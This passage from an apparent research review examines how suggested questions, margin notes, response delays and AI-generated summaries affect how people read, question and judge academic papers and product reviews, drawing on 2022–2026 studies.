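If readers clicked the four buttons at random, the model-written question would get 25% of the clicks. It got less than half that share at the conference but well over 25% in the interviews. Fok and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts were more relevant to the interviewees, since the researchers had picked papers to suit each of them. A reader who knows the field and cares about the paper has specific questions, which a specific suggestion can match, while someone browsing an unfamiliar paper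 may only want a term defined or a little more detail.

The third study suggests that relevance is at most part of the explanation. Its participants all chose from the same 80 papers, which were not selected for them individually, and the model-written question still took 38.9% of clicks. The topic did suit them, because the researchers had chosen a conference that matched their interests. But both laboratory studies also gave participants a tutorial, an assigned task and a fixed amount of time, and conference visitors had none of these. Many visitors were probably just seeing what Qlarify did. "Expand" takes an instant to read and sits in the middle of the palette, while a full question has to be read and judged before it is useful. With two clicks per visitor, few people had the chance to learn that the fourth button was worth reading.

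No study varied one of these factors while holding the others constant, so the reason remains a guess. High uptake in a supervised session may not continue after release. A product team relying only on the interviews would have expected people to choose the model-written question more than three times as often as they did.

### The pull of the underline

The underlines had a more consistent effect than the wording of the questions. Several interviewees took them as a guide to which parts of the abstract mattered. One noticed that she "tended to default to whatever was already underlined" and found it hard to remember that she could select anything else. Another wanted to click every underline for fear of missing something, and felt overwhelmed because each answer contained more underlines.

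That second reaction may be the bigger problem for triage. The researcher has an hour for 100 abstracts, or 36 seconds each. If the interface keeps suggesting interesting questions about each abstract, she could learn a great deal about ten papers but run out of time to look at the other 90.

Underlining also draws a reader's attention to whatever the abstract mentions. To compare trials, she needs the same fact from each, such as the number of patients, but an abstract that gives no hint of the number has no phrase to underline. Participants in the third study noticed this limitation. They found Qlarify good for digging into particular points but the blank box better for general questions about a paper, and many wanted both.

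Fok and colleagues checked 120 answers from the conference against the papers and found 105 entirely accurate. Seven contained false details, such as an invented number or a wrongly expanded acronym. The other eight stated that the information was not in the paper, often because the software could not properly read the table containing it.

None of the nine interviewees mentioned an error. They received about 187 answers in total, and at the error rate found in the conference sample, about 11 would have contained a false detail. That estimate is rough because the sample weighted each kind of question equally, while the interviewees used some kinds more than others. Still, they were researchers reading in their own fields, and some had started with a paper they already knew in order to test the system. The team itself found the errors only by checking answers extensively against the papers.

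Suggested questions may make such errors harder to catch. A reader who asks how many patients took part often has a rough figure in mind, and an answer of 20,000 will surprise her. If she asks only because a phrase was underlined, she may have no expectation to compare the answer with. Qlarify's studies did not test this. Later experiments have directly studied a separate question, whether a link to the evidence prompts readers to check it.

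### Better conversations, similar answers

Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, tested suggestions by measuring the final product. They asked 31 crowd workers to answer customers' questions about iPhones, such as what size a screenshot for the App Store should be. Each person wrote four replies under four conditions, always with a reference document that contained the answer. In one condition they had only the document. In the other three they could also chat with GPT-4, which had already received the question and the document. One of these was a plain chat, one listed a few key sentences from the document, and one had three buttons above the message box.

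The buttons were the same for everyone. They sent GPT-4 requests to summarise the document, paraphrase the customer's question, or explain how it could help. The experiment therefore tested whether ready-made messages help people, but did not measure how well a model writes them.

People got more successful replies from GPT-4 with the buttons than with the key sentences (p < 0.01). The evidence for an advantage over plain chat was weaker (p < 0.1). Another 106 people then compared the finished answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. Song and colleagues used the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players, to turn these choices into ratings with an average of 1,500.

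| Who wrote the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1,592 |
| Person with chat and suggested messages | 1,525 |
| Person with the document only | 1,501 |
| Person with plain chat | 1,486 |
| Person with chat and key sentences | 1,467 |

No two of these averages differed significantly at the 5% level. Suggestions improved the conversation but did not measurably improve the answers, and several features of the set-up could explain why.

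Part of the improvement came from people sending more messages when they had buttons than when they had key sentences, since Song and colleagues counted the number of successful replies. GPT-4 also rarely made mistakes on the requests that the buttons sent. A competent paraphrase of the customer's question counts as a successful reply, even though it doesn't help the writer find the size of a screenshot.

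There was also little room to reduce failures, because the researchers classed 115 of GPT-4's 126 replies in the main study as successful. In a pilot with 12 people, 37% of its replies had been unhelpful or meaningless, often because it lacked the context. Giving it the question and the document in advance prevented many of these failures.

A good reply from the AI helps the customer only if the writer uses it. When a customer asked for the screenshot size, one writer who had the buttons answered that this was standard practice and the instructions were clear. That answer was one of the worst rated. The paper attributes most of the variation in ratings to differences between writers. With 31 writers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the buttons.

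Song and colleagues also compared the seven best answers from each condition. People with suggestions (1,645) and people with plain chat (1,639) did significantly better than GPT-4 alone. But GPT-4 had written only seven answers in total, so the test compared roughly the best quarter of the human answers with all of GPT-4's, and the result reflects that selection more than the effect of working with AI. Even people with no AI scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 1,617.

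### Follow-up questions in everyday use

Reported use of suggested questions varies widely across studies from 2025 and 2026. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which tested a tool that explains automated plans, 61.7% of the 1,679 questions people asked came from the suggestions. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) report that users of their general-purpose WhatsApp chatbot chose a suggested follow-up as their next action only 4.3% of the time. They contrast this with ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant for community health workers in India, where most questions came from suggestions.

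Some of that gap arises because the first figure is a share of questions asked, while the second is a share of opportunities to use a suggestion. For example, a reader might receive 100 answers with suggestions, tap a suggestion after five of them, and type only three questions of her own. A company could truthfully report either that suggestions account for 62.5% of her follow-up questions or that she used them after 5% of answers.

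Even so, WaLLM's suggestions did poorly on both counts, probably because of the layout. Over 11 months, its 96 users typed 5,671 questions but took fewer than 1,200 actions with the follow-up feature, including browsing. A WhatsApp message had room for three buttons, so the designers put the suggestions behind one of them. Users had to ask for suggestions, wait for a new message and then choose. Of these requests, 64% led to at least one selection, which suggests that people disliked the extra steps more than the questions. In ASHABot, related questions opened directly from each response.

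Position also affected which questions people chose. WaLLM generated six follow-ups at a time but displayed only two, and users had to press another button to see the rest. The two displayed questions received 89% of the selections. If people had chosen evenly among the six, those two would have received a third.

### What the generator is after

The instructions to WaLLM's model require the first two questions to dig into the current topic, the next two to move to a related topic, and the last two to go somewhere new. Displaying the first pair therefore led most users to go deeper into their topic and few to move to another. According to the same instructions, the whole list is meant to make users "want to keep using the chatbot". That aim makes sense for Eltigani and colleagues, who were studying engagement, but a researcher with 100 abstracts would prefer suggestions that let her stop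 sooner.

Reading tools more often aim to suggest relevant questions. *DocVoyager* (Lee, Lipka and colleagues, 2025) presents a reader for academic papers that suggests questions based on a person's goal and what they have already done. Study participants found it easy to focus on information relevant to their goals. For a researcher deciding whether a trial belongs in her review, such a tool could suggest asking about the control group, even if the abstract doesn't mention one. *Persona-SQ* (2024) gives a model the document, a profession and a list of goals, and asks for questions that fit them and cover as much useful information as possible.

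A suggested question can be relevant but not worth clicking. In *LinkNav*, Joseph, Healey and colleagues (2026) consider a question good if it arises in one part of a paper and is answered much later. They used language models to write questions for each passage, then searched for the answers. About 65% of the questions led to no useful link, because the answer was in the same passage, the next one or an earlier one. The three models they tried also generated different questions. Any two shared only 15% to 24% of their links, so the choice of model largely determines which connections a reader is shown.

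Commercial systems have a more convenient signal of success, which is clicks. At ByteDance, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, trained a model to write the questions that a chatbot shows before a user has typed anything. A scoring model predicts whether this user will click on a question and how many sessions will follow. Training then favours lists with a high value of

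V = average predicted engagement + λ × diversity

where diversity measures how much the questions on the list differ in meaning, and λ sets how much that counts. To see what the second term does, take two lists with invented scores. One has three near-copies of a popular question, with an average engagement of 0.30 and a diversity of 0.1. The other has three different questions, with 0.26 and 0.6. If λ is zero, the near-copies win. If λ is 0.2, they score 0.32 and the varied list wins with 0.38.

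The experiments showed the same tendency. When Zheng and colleagues trained on users' interactions without the diversity term, a keyword-based measure of variety fell from 29.0 to 12.9, compared with 28.8 when they included the term. This is the most direct evidence that suggestions can become narrower, and it shows that the training target is the cause. In a live test lasting more than a month, the full system raised clicks by about 9.4% and the number of days people used the product by about 0.18%. The paper's abstract overstates both figures tenfold. The extra clicks do not show that people learned more, and some may have replaced questions that users would otherwise have typed.

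Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, object to clicks as a target. Working on a shopping assistant at Alibaba, they point out that people may click on a suggestion that the assistant cannot answer, that rests on a falsehood, or that adds nothing. A new product also has too few clicks to learn from. They used a language model to score each suggestion instead:

reward = answerability × factuality × information gain

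The scores are multiplied, so a suggestion that scores zero on any of them gets no reward. For example, a question about a phone that does not exist gets no reward, even if it is fluent and looks tempting.

The third factor, information gain, means that the suggestion must add something specific to what the shopper typed, such as a brand, a feature or a price. In one of the examples given to the scoring model, a shopper wants to buy a router, and the approved follow-up asks for Xiaomi routers under 2,500 Philippine pesos with Wi-Fi 6, none of which the shopper had mentioned. A shopper who clicks on a suggestion may therefore be expressing a preference that came from the suggestion.

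Sun and colleagues judged the live system by business results. Compared with an earlier version, it increased chat activity by 6.81%, orders by 8.47% and the value of sales by 12.81%. These measures suit a shop, where better questions can bring longer conversations and more purchases. In triage, activity can be a poor measure of how good the questions are, because a reader who asks one decisive question and rejects the paper has been served well but generates almost no activity.

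### Do suggestions narrow what people ask?

Song and colleagues worry that people will rely on suggested prompts and explore less for themselves, and some Qlarify users feared something similar for new researchers. Whether they are right depends on what counts as exploring less, because suggestions could change how many questions readers ask, how good those questions are, and whether they include any that the readers would not have thought of.

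Qlarify's users asked 15.0 questions per session, compared with 9.6 when they had only a blank box, but they wrote far fewer themselves. If 11.1% of the 15.0 questions were in the reader's own words, that is between one and two per session. Users chose the phrase to ask about more often than that, in about four cases out of 15. Someone could cite this experiment to argue either that suggested questions encourage readers to ask more or that they discourage readers from writing their own.

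There is little evidence on the quality of the suggested questions. Some participants found the answers from the blank box too general, which Fok and colleagues attribute to the generic questions people ask without guidance. Participants also rated Qlarify higher than the blank box for the information they gained (5.8 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant. Sun and colleagues graded the suggestions directly, using an automatic judge that agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, but they graded usefulness for shopping. For the researcher, a good question is one whose answer could change her decision about a paper. "How many patients took part?" meets that standard more often than "What does 'tailored' mean?", but a click on either is logged the same way.

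Neither the Qlarify studies nor Song and colleagues' experiment measured whether suggestions prompted questions that readers would not have thought of themselves. Qlarify's interviewees described both possibilities. One said that the suggestion was nearly always the question already in mind, so it only saved some typing. Others used the underlines to find out what they should be curious about. An experiment could distinguish these cases by having readers write down their questions before any suggestions appear, much as a sequential design records a first answer before showing the advice. It could also check whether suggestions lead different readers to ask the same questions, which no individual reader could notice.

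There is some evidence of what suggested questions leave out. Jahanbakhsh, Nouri and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Questions that Arise When Working with Business Documents*, collected questions from 59 people working on Word documents, with no suggestions to influence them. Few of the questions could be answered by a passage in the document. Many others had to be answered by the author, a colleague or an expert. These people were often writing or reviewing the documents, so their needs differ from those of someone sorting papers. But readers of finished texts also ask questions that the text alone cannot answer. ProQuest's *Academic AI in practice* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, reports that students commonly ask whether an article is relevant to their research topic, which a model that sees only the article could not suggest as a question.

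Qlarify drops phrases for which it finds no answer in the paper, and LinkNav discards questions that the paper doesn't answer. This filtering saves readers useless clicks, but in triage a missing answer can be the most important thing about a paper. If a paper on a trial of text-message reminders never reports how many patients dropped out, a researcher has good reason to doubt the result. A generator that offers only answerable questions will never suggest asking about dropouts, so she will discover the omission only if she thinks to ask.

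## How the effort of asking changes what readers ask

Asking a question takes more effort than just thinking of it. Researchers in human-computer interaction call the time and effort an interface demands for an action its interaction cost. Suppose a reader is looking at an abstract about a six-month trial of text-message reminders and wants to know how many patients dropped out. She has to notice that the abstract doesn't give the number, put her question into words, move from the abstract to the text box, type the question, and wait. Then she has to relate the answer to the paper, perhaps by finding the table it came from.

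An interface can make some of these steps cheaper and others more expensive.

| Part of the cost | What can lower it | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | A visible list of contents, or a question written by the software | An empty question box with no view of the documents |
| Wording the question | Selecting a passage and typing "explain this", or a slider in place of a follow-up request | A separate chat pane, where the reader has to describe the passage |
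| Moving to the input box | A note in the margin | A separate chat pane |
| Waiting | A faster model | A slower model, or a delay added on purpose |
| Relating the answer to the text | An answer that stays beside its passage | A long chat history |

Suppose, using invented times, that a reader takes 12 seconds to word a question, 4 to move to the question box and back, 9 to wait for the answer, and 20 to check it against the paper. The total is 45 seconds, more than the 36 she has for each abstract. A box beside the text might save the 4 seconds of moving and half of the wording time, which would reduce the total to 35. She would save more by skipping the check, which she can do in any interface. The total doesn't include noticing a gap, because a reader who misses one spends no time on it.

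### A note in the margin or a chat beside the text

Most reading software puts its chat in a separate pane. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) moved the exchange into the margin, where it looks like a comment in a word processor. The reader selects a passage and types a request next to it, and the answer stays there. This should make requests easier to word, save the reader from switching panes, and let her find old answers without scrolling through a chat.

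Three online experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, each with new participants who tried every version. Participants read non-fiction texts of about 500 words at an eighth-grade reading level and had to collect exactly three notes or answers on each. Two hours later, they had 60 seconds per text to answer six multiple-choice questions from memory.

In the experiment on chat panes and margin notes, the 26 valid participants showed no significant difference between the two in comprehension (p = 0.81), reading time or reported effort. Seventeen of them ranked the margin notes first. The clearest difference was in how they worded their requests. In the margin, 37% of requests used words such as "this" or "they" to point at something in the document, while 22% of chat requests used such words, mostly to refer to an earlier message. One chat user asked what wagon wheels were made of before iron, while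 a margin user selected the passage on wheel materials and asked how much of an impact "this" had on the world. The margin notes therefore made questions easier to word. Everyone had to ask three questions, so it is unknown whether the margin notes also led people to ask more.

In the next experiment, 30 people either selected three passages for the model to summarise or pressed a button to let the model choose them. Selecting by hand took 39 seconds longer per text and felt like more effort (median 35 on a 100-point scale, against 14). Comprehension again did not differ significantly (p = 0.20), yet 23 of the 30 preferred to select. The model tended to choose passages near the beginning, whereas people spread theirs through the text. Joshi and Vogel suggest that choosing a passage makes readers identify what they don't understand, which a model cannot detect. For the researcher, automatic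 selection could also leave no notes at the end of a paper, where authors often put their limitations.

The last experiment varied how much of the note the reader wrote. Each of 32 people read six texts, one with each kind of note:

- a finished summary
- a summary with blanks to fill in
- an answer to the reader's own request
- a practice question for the reader to answer
- the reader's own note, with feedback from the model
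- the reader's own note, with no AI

The median score was four out of six with finished summaries and five with every other kind, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Participants rated finished summaries the least mentally demanding, with a median of 11.5 out of 100, compared with 61 for unaided notes. They ranked the fill-in-the-blank summaries first overall and unaided notes last.

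Joshi and Vogel conclude that ready-made summaries may harm comprehension less than people assume. In further tests they waited 24 hours before the quiz, or used graduate-level texts with scores out of 12, and still found no significant differences. But most adults can read 500 words in about two minutes, and participants typically spent longer than that on each text, so they had little reason to let the notes replace the reading. These results may not apply to a researcher facing a 20-page paper, who has a strong reason to read only the notes.

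### Asking about documents without opening them

Margin notes keep the document on the screen, but a chatbot can replace it. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what people learn when a chatbot replaces the document. The 16 participants were blind or had low vision and used screen readers, which turn on-screen text into speech or braille. Screen reader users cannot glance over a page, so they take longer than sighted readers to move through linked documents, and a chatbot could save them more effort.

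The team invented two fictional worlds so that nobody could know about them in advance, and wrote 25 linked documents about each. Every participant explored one world by reading its documents and the other, on a different day, by questioning a chatbot. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had all 25 documents for its world. Participants then described the world from memory, as if to a friend, while a researcher mapped the topics they mentioned and the connections between them.

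| Average per participant | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents visited | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Main topics remembered | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Subtopics remembered | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Connections described | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Errors | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Error rate | 12% | 26% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in subtopics. For the chatbot, a document counted as visited if an answer contained the equivalent of at least five consecutive sentences from it. The researchers saw no false answers from the chatbot, so the extra errors probably came from participants misremembering or guessing to fill gaps. The chatbot's one advantage was that its users' maps, though smaller, were more densely connected, perhaps because its answers often combined several documents.

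Participants also had to apply what they knew, for example by proposing a policy on whether one of the worlds should modernise its kinship laws. Five of the 16 could not give a coherent answer after using the chatbot, compared with two after reading the documents. The answers people gave after reading the documents also covered more topics and contained fewer errors.

Most participants did not notice the difference. Ten thought they had learned more with the chatbot, although 11 had learned more from the documents. Nine felt more confident answering the policy question after using the chatbot, but none of them had done better with it. Overall preferences split about evenly.

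The chatbot made it easy to find a particular fact but harder to notice what was missing. Readers of the documents had an index of everything available, while chatbot users knew only that there were 25 documents. One chatbot user said, "I didn't know what questions to ask it". Nine participants had trouble getting an overview from the chatbot, and six did not realise that asking for one might help.

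The documents also had an advantage unrelated to asking, because participants could explore the maps and diagrams by touch, using raised overlays on a tablet that spoke a description of each area. The chatbot could only describe them in words. Cipriano and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of touch from the other differences between the documents and the chatbot. The gap between the two might also differ for sighted readers, who can skim a page quickly. Someone sorting papers can usually keep the chatbot open, so she needs to remember less than these participants did. But she still has to judge when she has asked enough, and the participants judged their own knowledge poorly.

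### Waiting two seconds or twenty

If waiting is part of the effort of asking, slower answers should lead to fewer questions. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), with 240 people who used GPT-4o for three short tasks. Some people did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. Each person had a fixed wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

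The delay did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent, or how often they edited prompts or copied answers. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, did report changing their approach because of the delay, for example by packing more into each prompt, but they were too few to shift the averages.

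Waiting changed what people thought of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the model's thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, while the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. Trust ratings did not change significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The same model wrote all the answers, so some people gave it credit for the wait. Designers who add delays to make readers more careful and discourage overreliance may therefore also make the answers seem better considered.

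The number of prompts may not stay stable across delays in triage. At about 5.7 prompts per person, the 20-second group waited roughly 100 seconds longer than the 2-second group, in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. If the researcher asked one question about each of her 100 abstracts, a 20-second delay would take up 33 minutes of her hour, compared with just over three minutes for a 2-second delay. Tan and colleagues note that their participants had no deadline. They also cite an earlier experiment in which adding half a second to every action made people explore less of the data in interactive charts. Clicking through questions about many abstracts may be more like exploring charts than composing a few prompts.

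### Answers that readers adjust or uncover

An answer can cause new problems if it is too technical or if the reader skims it. Two small studies from 2026 changed what readers could do with an answer once they had it.

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, added a slider with five levels of complexity to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. A reader who finds an answer too hard can move the slider instead of writing another request. Sixteen people, mostly academics with a background in science or engineering, explored unfamiliar scientific topics for 15 minutes with the slider and 15 with an ordinary chat. Thirteen valued the control the slider gave them. In the ordinary chat, seven typed the level they wanted into a follow-up prompt, including four who had not yet seen the slider. The prompts from those four are good evidence that people wanted to adjust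 the level before anyone showed them a tool for it. The study did not measure comprehension, so it cannot show whether people understood more after choosing their own level.

The slider also works only if higher levels give more technical answers, and ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct. Panigrahi and August then had several models write five versions of the answer to each of 98 scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning was the best at adjusting jargon, but it increased jargon at every step for only 46% of the questions. Length rose more reliably, so a reader who moved the slider up could get a longer answer that was no more technical.

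In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made answers from their GPT-5.2-based tutor slightly harder to read by covering hints and explanations with a layer that learners had to scratch off with the mouse. Eight computer science doctoral students studied one mathematical proof with this layer and another with plain text, then took a ten-question quiz on each.

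The eight students averaged 80.0% with the layer and 77.5% without it, or 64 correct answers in total compared with 62. They asked an average of 3.75 questions each with the layer and 4.38 without, a difference of about five questions in total. Chen and colleagues report no significance tests for these figures, and one student having an unusual day could account for either gap. The students said that scratching helped them focus, but there were only eight of them, they had similar training, and the layer was new to them, so their comments cannot show that it helps learning or that the appeal lasts. Chen and colleagues add that any benefit might come simply from slower reading.

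### Deeper reading or a substitute for it

Readers sometimes ask more questions when asking is easier or faster. Qlarify's users, who could click on suggestions, asked more, but people who waited 2 seconds for GPT-4o prompted it no more than people who waited 20. One possible reason is that suggestions save readers from having to think of a question and word it, whereas waiting takes only time, which they can use to reread or plan. Nobody has tested this by changing one of these demands at a time in the same reading task.

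The margin-note experiments did not grade the questions, so a larger number of them is not evidence of greater depth. A short question such as "why does this matter?" can also be more searching than a long one. The best evidence that an AI exchange can deepen reading comes from an interface that left much of the work to readers. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 46 students read six papers over two weeks. The software generated critical questions about each section, and the students had to write an answer before they saw any feedback. One group then got comments from a single AI agent, another from several agents representing different disciplines, and a third got only a fixed reminder to improve the answer.

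Graders scored the students' critical thinking on other papers before and after the two weeks. Scores rose significantly in both groups with AI comments but not in the group with the reminder. All three groups answered questions, so the AI comments probably caused the improvement. The workload students reported did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because critical reading was demanding for everyone. The software saved students the effort of noticing gaps but still made them answer the questions, whereas an ordinary chatbot supplies answers but leaves users to notice the gaps.

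AI comments could draw students' attention away from the paper. Twelve of the 15 students with several AI agents never highlighted or commented on the paper's text, compared with four of the 15 who had one agent. Fang and colleagues found that students with several agents spent their effort comparing the agents' responses instead.

What readers do besides asking questions seems to affect their comprehension more than how easily they can ask. Joshi and Vogel describe a 2025 experiment in which Kreijkes and colleagues tested secondary school students three days after they had studied a text. Students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only questioned the chatbot. However, students found that questioning the chatbot took less effort and was more enjoyable.

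The strongest evidence that readers substitute AI text for the source is how little time they spend in the source. Qlarify's users spent far less time in the PDFs than people without AI. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) shows when turning to a model first helps and when it hurts. In the study, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents of varying relevance and reliability and write an essay justifying a decision. Some could use a language model from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all.

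In a study by Zhi and colleagues, participants read documents and wrote essays, some with an AI model from the start. With 10 minutes, people who started with the model wrote better essays than people who began on their own. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones and also remembered less of the documents. The longer session greatly helped people who began on their own but did little for those who began with the model. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, despite these effects. The study compared having a model with not having one, which is a bigger change than making questions easier to ask, and its participants were writing essays rather than sorting papers.

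Still, the reversal fits the two stages of the researcher's work. With 36 seconds per abstract, she is like the people who had 10 minutes, and quick answers can tell her about papers she would otherwise never open. Once she has chosen a dozen papers and has an afternoon to read them, she will probably learn more by reading each one before asking about it.

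## What AI summaries do to judgement and to reading the source

Many search pages and reading tools now show a summary before the reader asks for one. The researcher with 100 abstracts can read a paragraph about five papers in perhaps 20 seconds, while reading the five abstracts would take her seven and a half minutes. Whether she benefits depends on what the paragraph leads her to believe and whether she still opens the papers when she needs to.

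### False statements, omissions and changed emphasis

Suppose an abstract reports that text-message reminders raised the share of patients taking their medicine from 60% to 68% after three months. It adds that the difference had disappeared after six months and that a quarter of the patients dropped out. A summary could mislead the researcher in three ways.

| Problem | What the summary might say | What could reveal the problem |
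|---|---|---|
| False statement | Reminders still helped after six months | The abstract, or knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Omission | Reminders raised the share from 60% to 68% after three months | The abstract, or the reader thinking to ask what happened later |
| Changed emphasis | Reminders brought a clear early improvement, though it later faded and some patients left | The abstract, read for its tone as well as its facts |

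A reader who sees only the summary can catch a false statement if it conflicts with something she knows or with another sentence in the summary, but most false statements about an unfamiliar paper conflict with neither. Omissions are harder to catch. If the summary doesn't mention dropouts, she can't tell whether the paper reported none or the model left them out. She can notice a change in emphasis only by reading both the summary and the paper. A link to the source makes the comparison faster, but only if she follows it. A doctor who reads only a summary of a patient's record has the same problem.

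Experience helps a little, since someone who has run trials knows to ask about dropouts. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission matters only if the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision. If the researcher cares only about the first three months, the summary in the second row tells her what she needs.

### A summary above the search results

Before testing their summary feature on people, Schott and colleagues checked how often such problems occur in academic search. They took ten queries from social scientists, such as "psychosocial stress", and had two models summarise the top five results for each. Three raters compared every summary with the catalogue records and agreed on a verdict. They judged five of the ten GPT-4o mini summaries fully correct, four partially correct and one incorrect. Of the ten summaries by Llama 4 Scout, an open model, they judged two correct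 and eight partially correct.

| Type of error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Detail that misrepresents the record or is not in it | 3 | 3 |
| Guess about how a result relates to the query | 3 | 0 |
| Search result left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 |
| Formatting or language fault | 0 | 2 |

Ten summaries are too few to estimate an error rate, since five correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 19% to 81%. Newer models have also surpassed both of the models tested. The types of error may last longer than the error rates. A rater traced one of the guesses to the prompt, which pushed the model to relate each result to the query but also forbade interpretation.

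Software can catch some of these errors before anyone sees them. Schott and colleagues suggest automatically checking that the summary mentions every result and that each study number exists in the database. Readers could also notice a missing result, because the numbered list is directly below the summary. None of these checks would catch a summary that mentions all five studies but makes a weak finding sound strong.

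In September 2025, the team tested the GPT-4o mini summaries with 30 people, 10 social scientists and 20 social science students. Each person did two ten-minute searches, one with the summaries and one without, and bookmarked useful results. One search was on a topic they knew and the other on an assigned topic.

| Average per person | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.9 | 23.7 |
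| Usefulness of the search engine (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.37 |
| Confidence in choosing results (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.43 |
| Results opened | 4.67 | 3.83 |
| Results bookmarked | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| Queries reworded | 4.73 | 4.27 |

All four ratings favoured the summaries, but none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. Mental demand, one of the six components of workload, did fall significantly, from a median of 42.5 to 30 (p = 0.04). Schott and colleagues treat this as exploratory, and a result like this could easily occur by chance when testing six components.

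People opened 18% fewer results with the summaries, but they also bookmarked 15% fewer. They opened about 0.8 results per bookmark with or without the summaries, so there is little sign that the summaries replaced reading. Even without AI, people bookmarked more results than they opened, probably because the search page showed a preview of each abstract. Nobody graded the bookmarks, so the study cannot show whether people with summaries chose better or worse papers.

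Half the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference. Those who liked the summaries mostly mentioned speed or having a place to start. Some of those who didn't like them said the summaries were redundant because they would have to check them anyway. The screen showed only the first four lines of a summary, about half of its text, and participants opened the rest about once per session on average. Whether a reader sees a caveat therefore depends on the layout as well as the model, because a caveat in the fifth line stays hidden unless the reader expands the summary.

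### When a summary changes the tone of a review

The best-known evidence that a summary can change decisions comes from online shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, then decided whether to buy. They said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading summaries and 52.3% of the time after reading the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper's abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%.

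The summaries in this experiment were not typical. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes in framing. In a reply to the paper's peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues specify that the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The experiment therefore compared misleadingly positive summaries with lukewarm or bad reviews. It shows that a change of tone can alter a decision, but not that AI summaries in general make people buy more.

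According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers' versions of a product, such as an electric kettle, and only one of the two reviews had a positively reframed summary. If so, the 52.3% baseline reflects a nearly even choice, which the summaries turned into a preference of about five to one. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the product when they read the reframed summary.

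To find out how often models change the tone, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label each original text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. They then counted the pairs with different labels:

framing-change rate = summaries with a different label from the original / all summaries

The average rate across all the models was 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four older or smaller models. Only about 4% of their summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review positive, the kind of change that the buying experiment tested. Shifts from positive to neutral were more common, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. In ordinary use, these models would have made products sound slightly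 less attractive overall. A 31-point effect on 4% of summaries would raise the purchase rate by little more than one percentage point on average, before counting shifts in the other direction.

Some of the 26% is likely to be labelling error. GPT-4o mini matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would have different labels even if no summary had changed the tone. The model's errors on a review and on its summary are probably related, which would lower that figure.

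A change of label is also not always a distortion. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and speed, complains about its storage and battery life, and then says they are returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary mentions both the praise and the complaints and ends with the return, so a shopper might find it closer to the customer's verdict than the neutral label. One peer reviewer objected that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising, and that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary should keep the review's sentiment, whether the summary is written by a person or a model.

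Newer models did not do better on this measure. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B, both from 2025, changed the label of 26.5% and 27.8% of Amazon reviews, compared with 16.0% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Prompting helped only slightly. Telling Llama 3 8B not to leave anything out or alter the sentiment lowered its rate on news interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%. None of these is a leading model today, so the rates may not apply to current products.

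### Reading the summary before or after the source

The buying experiment gave people either the summary or the review, but a real page usually offers both. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters. They asked 278 people to each consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

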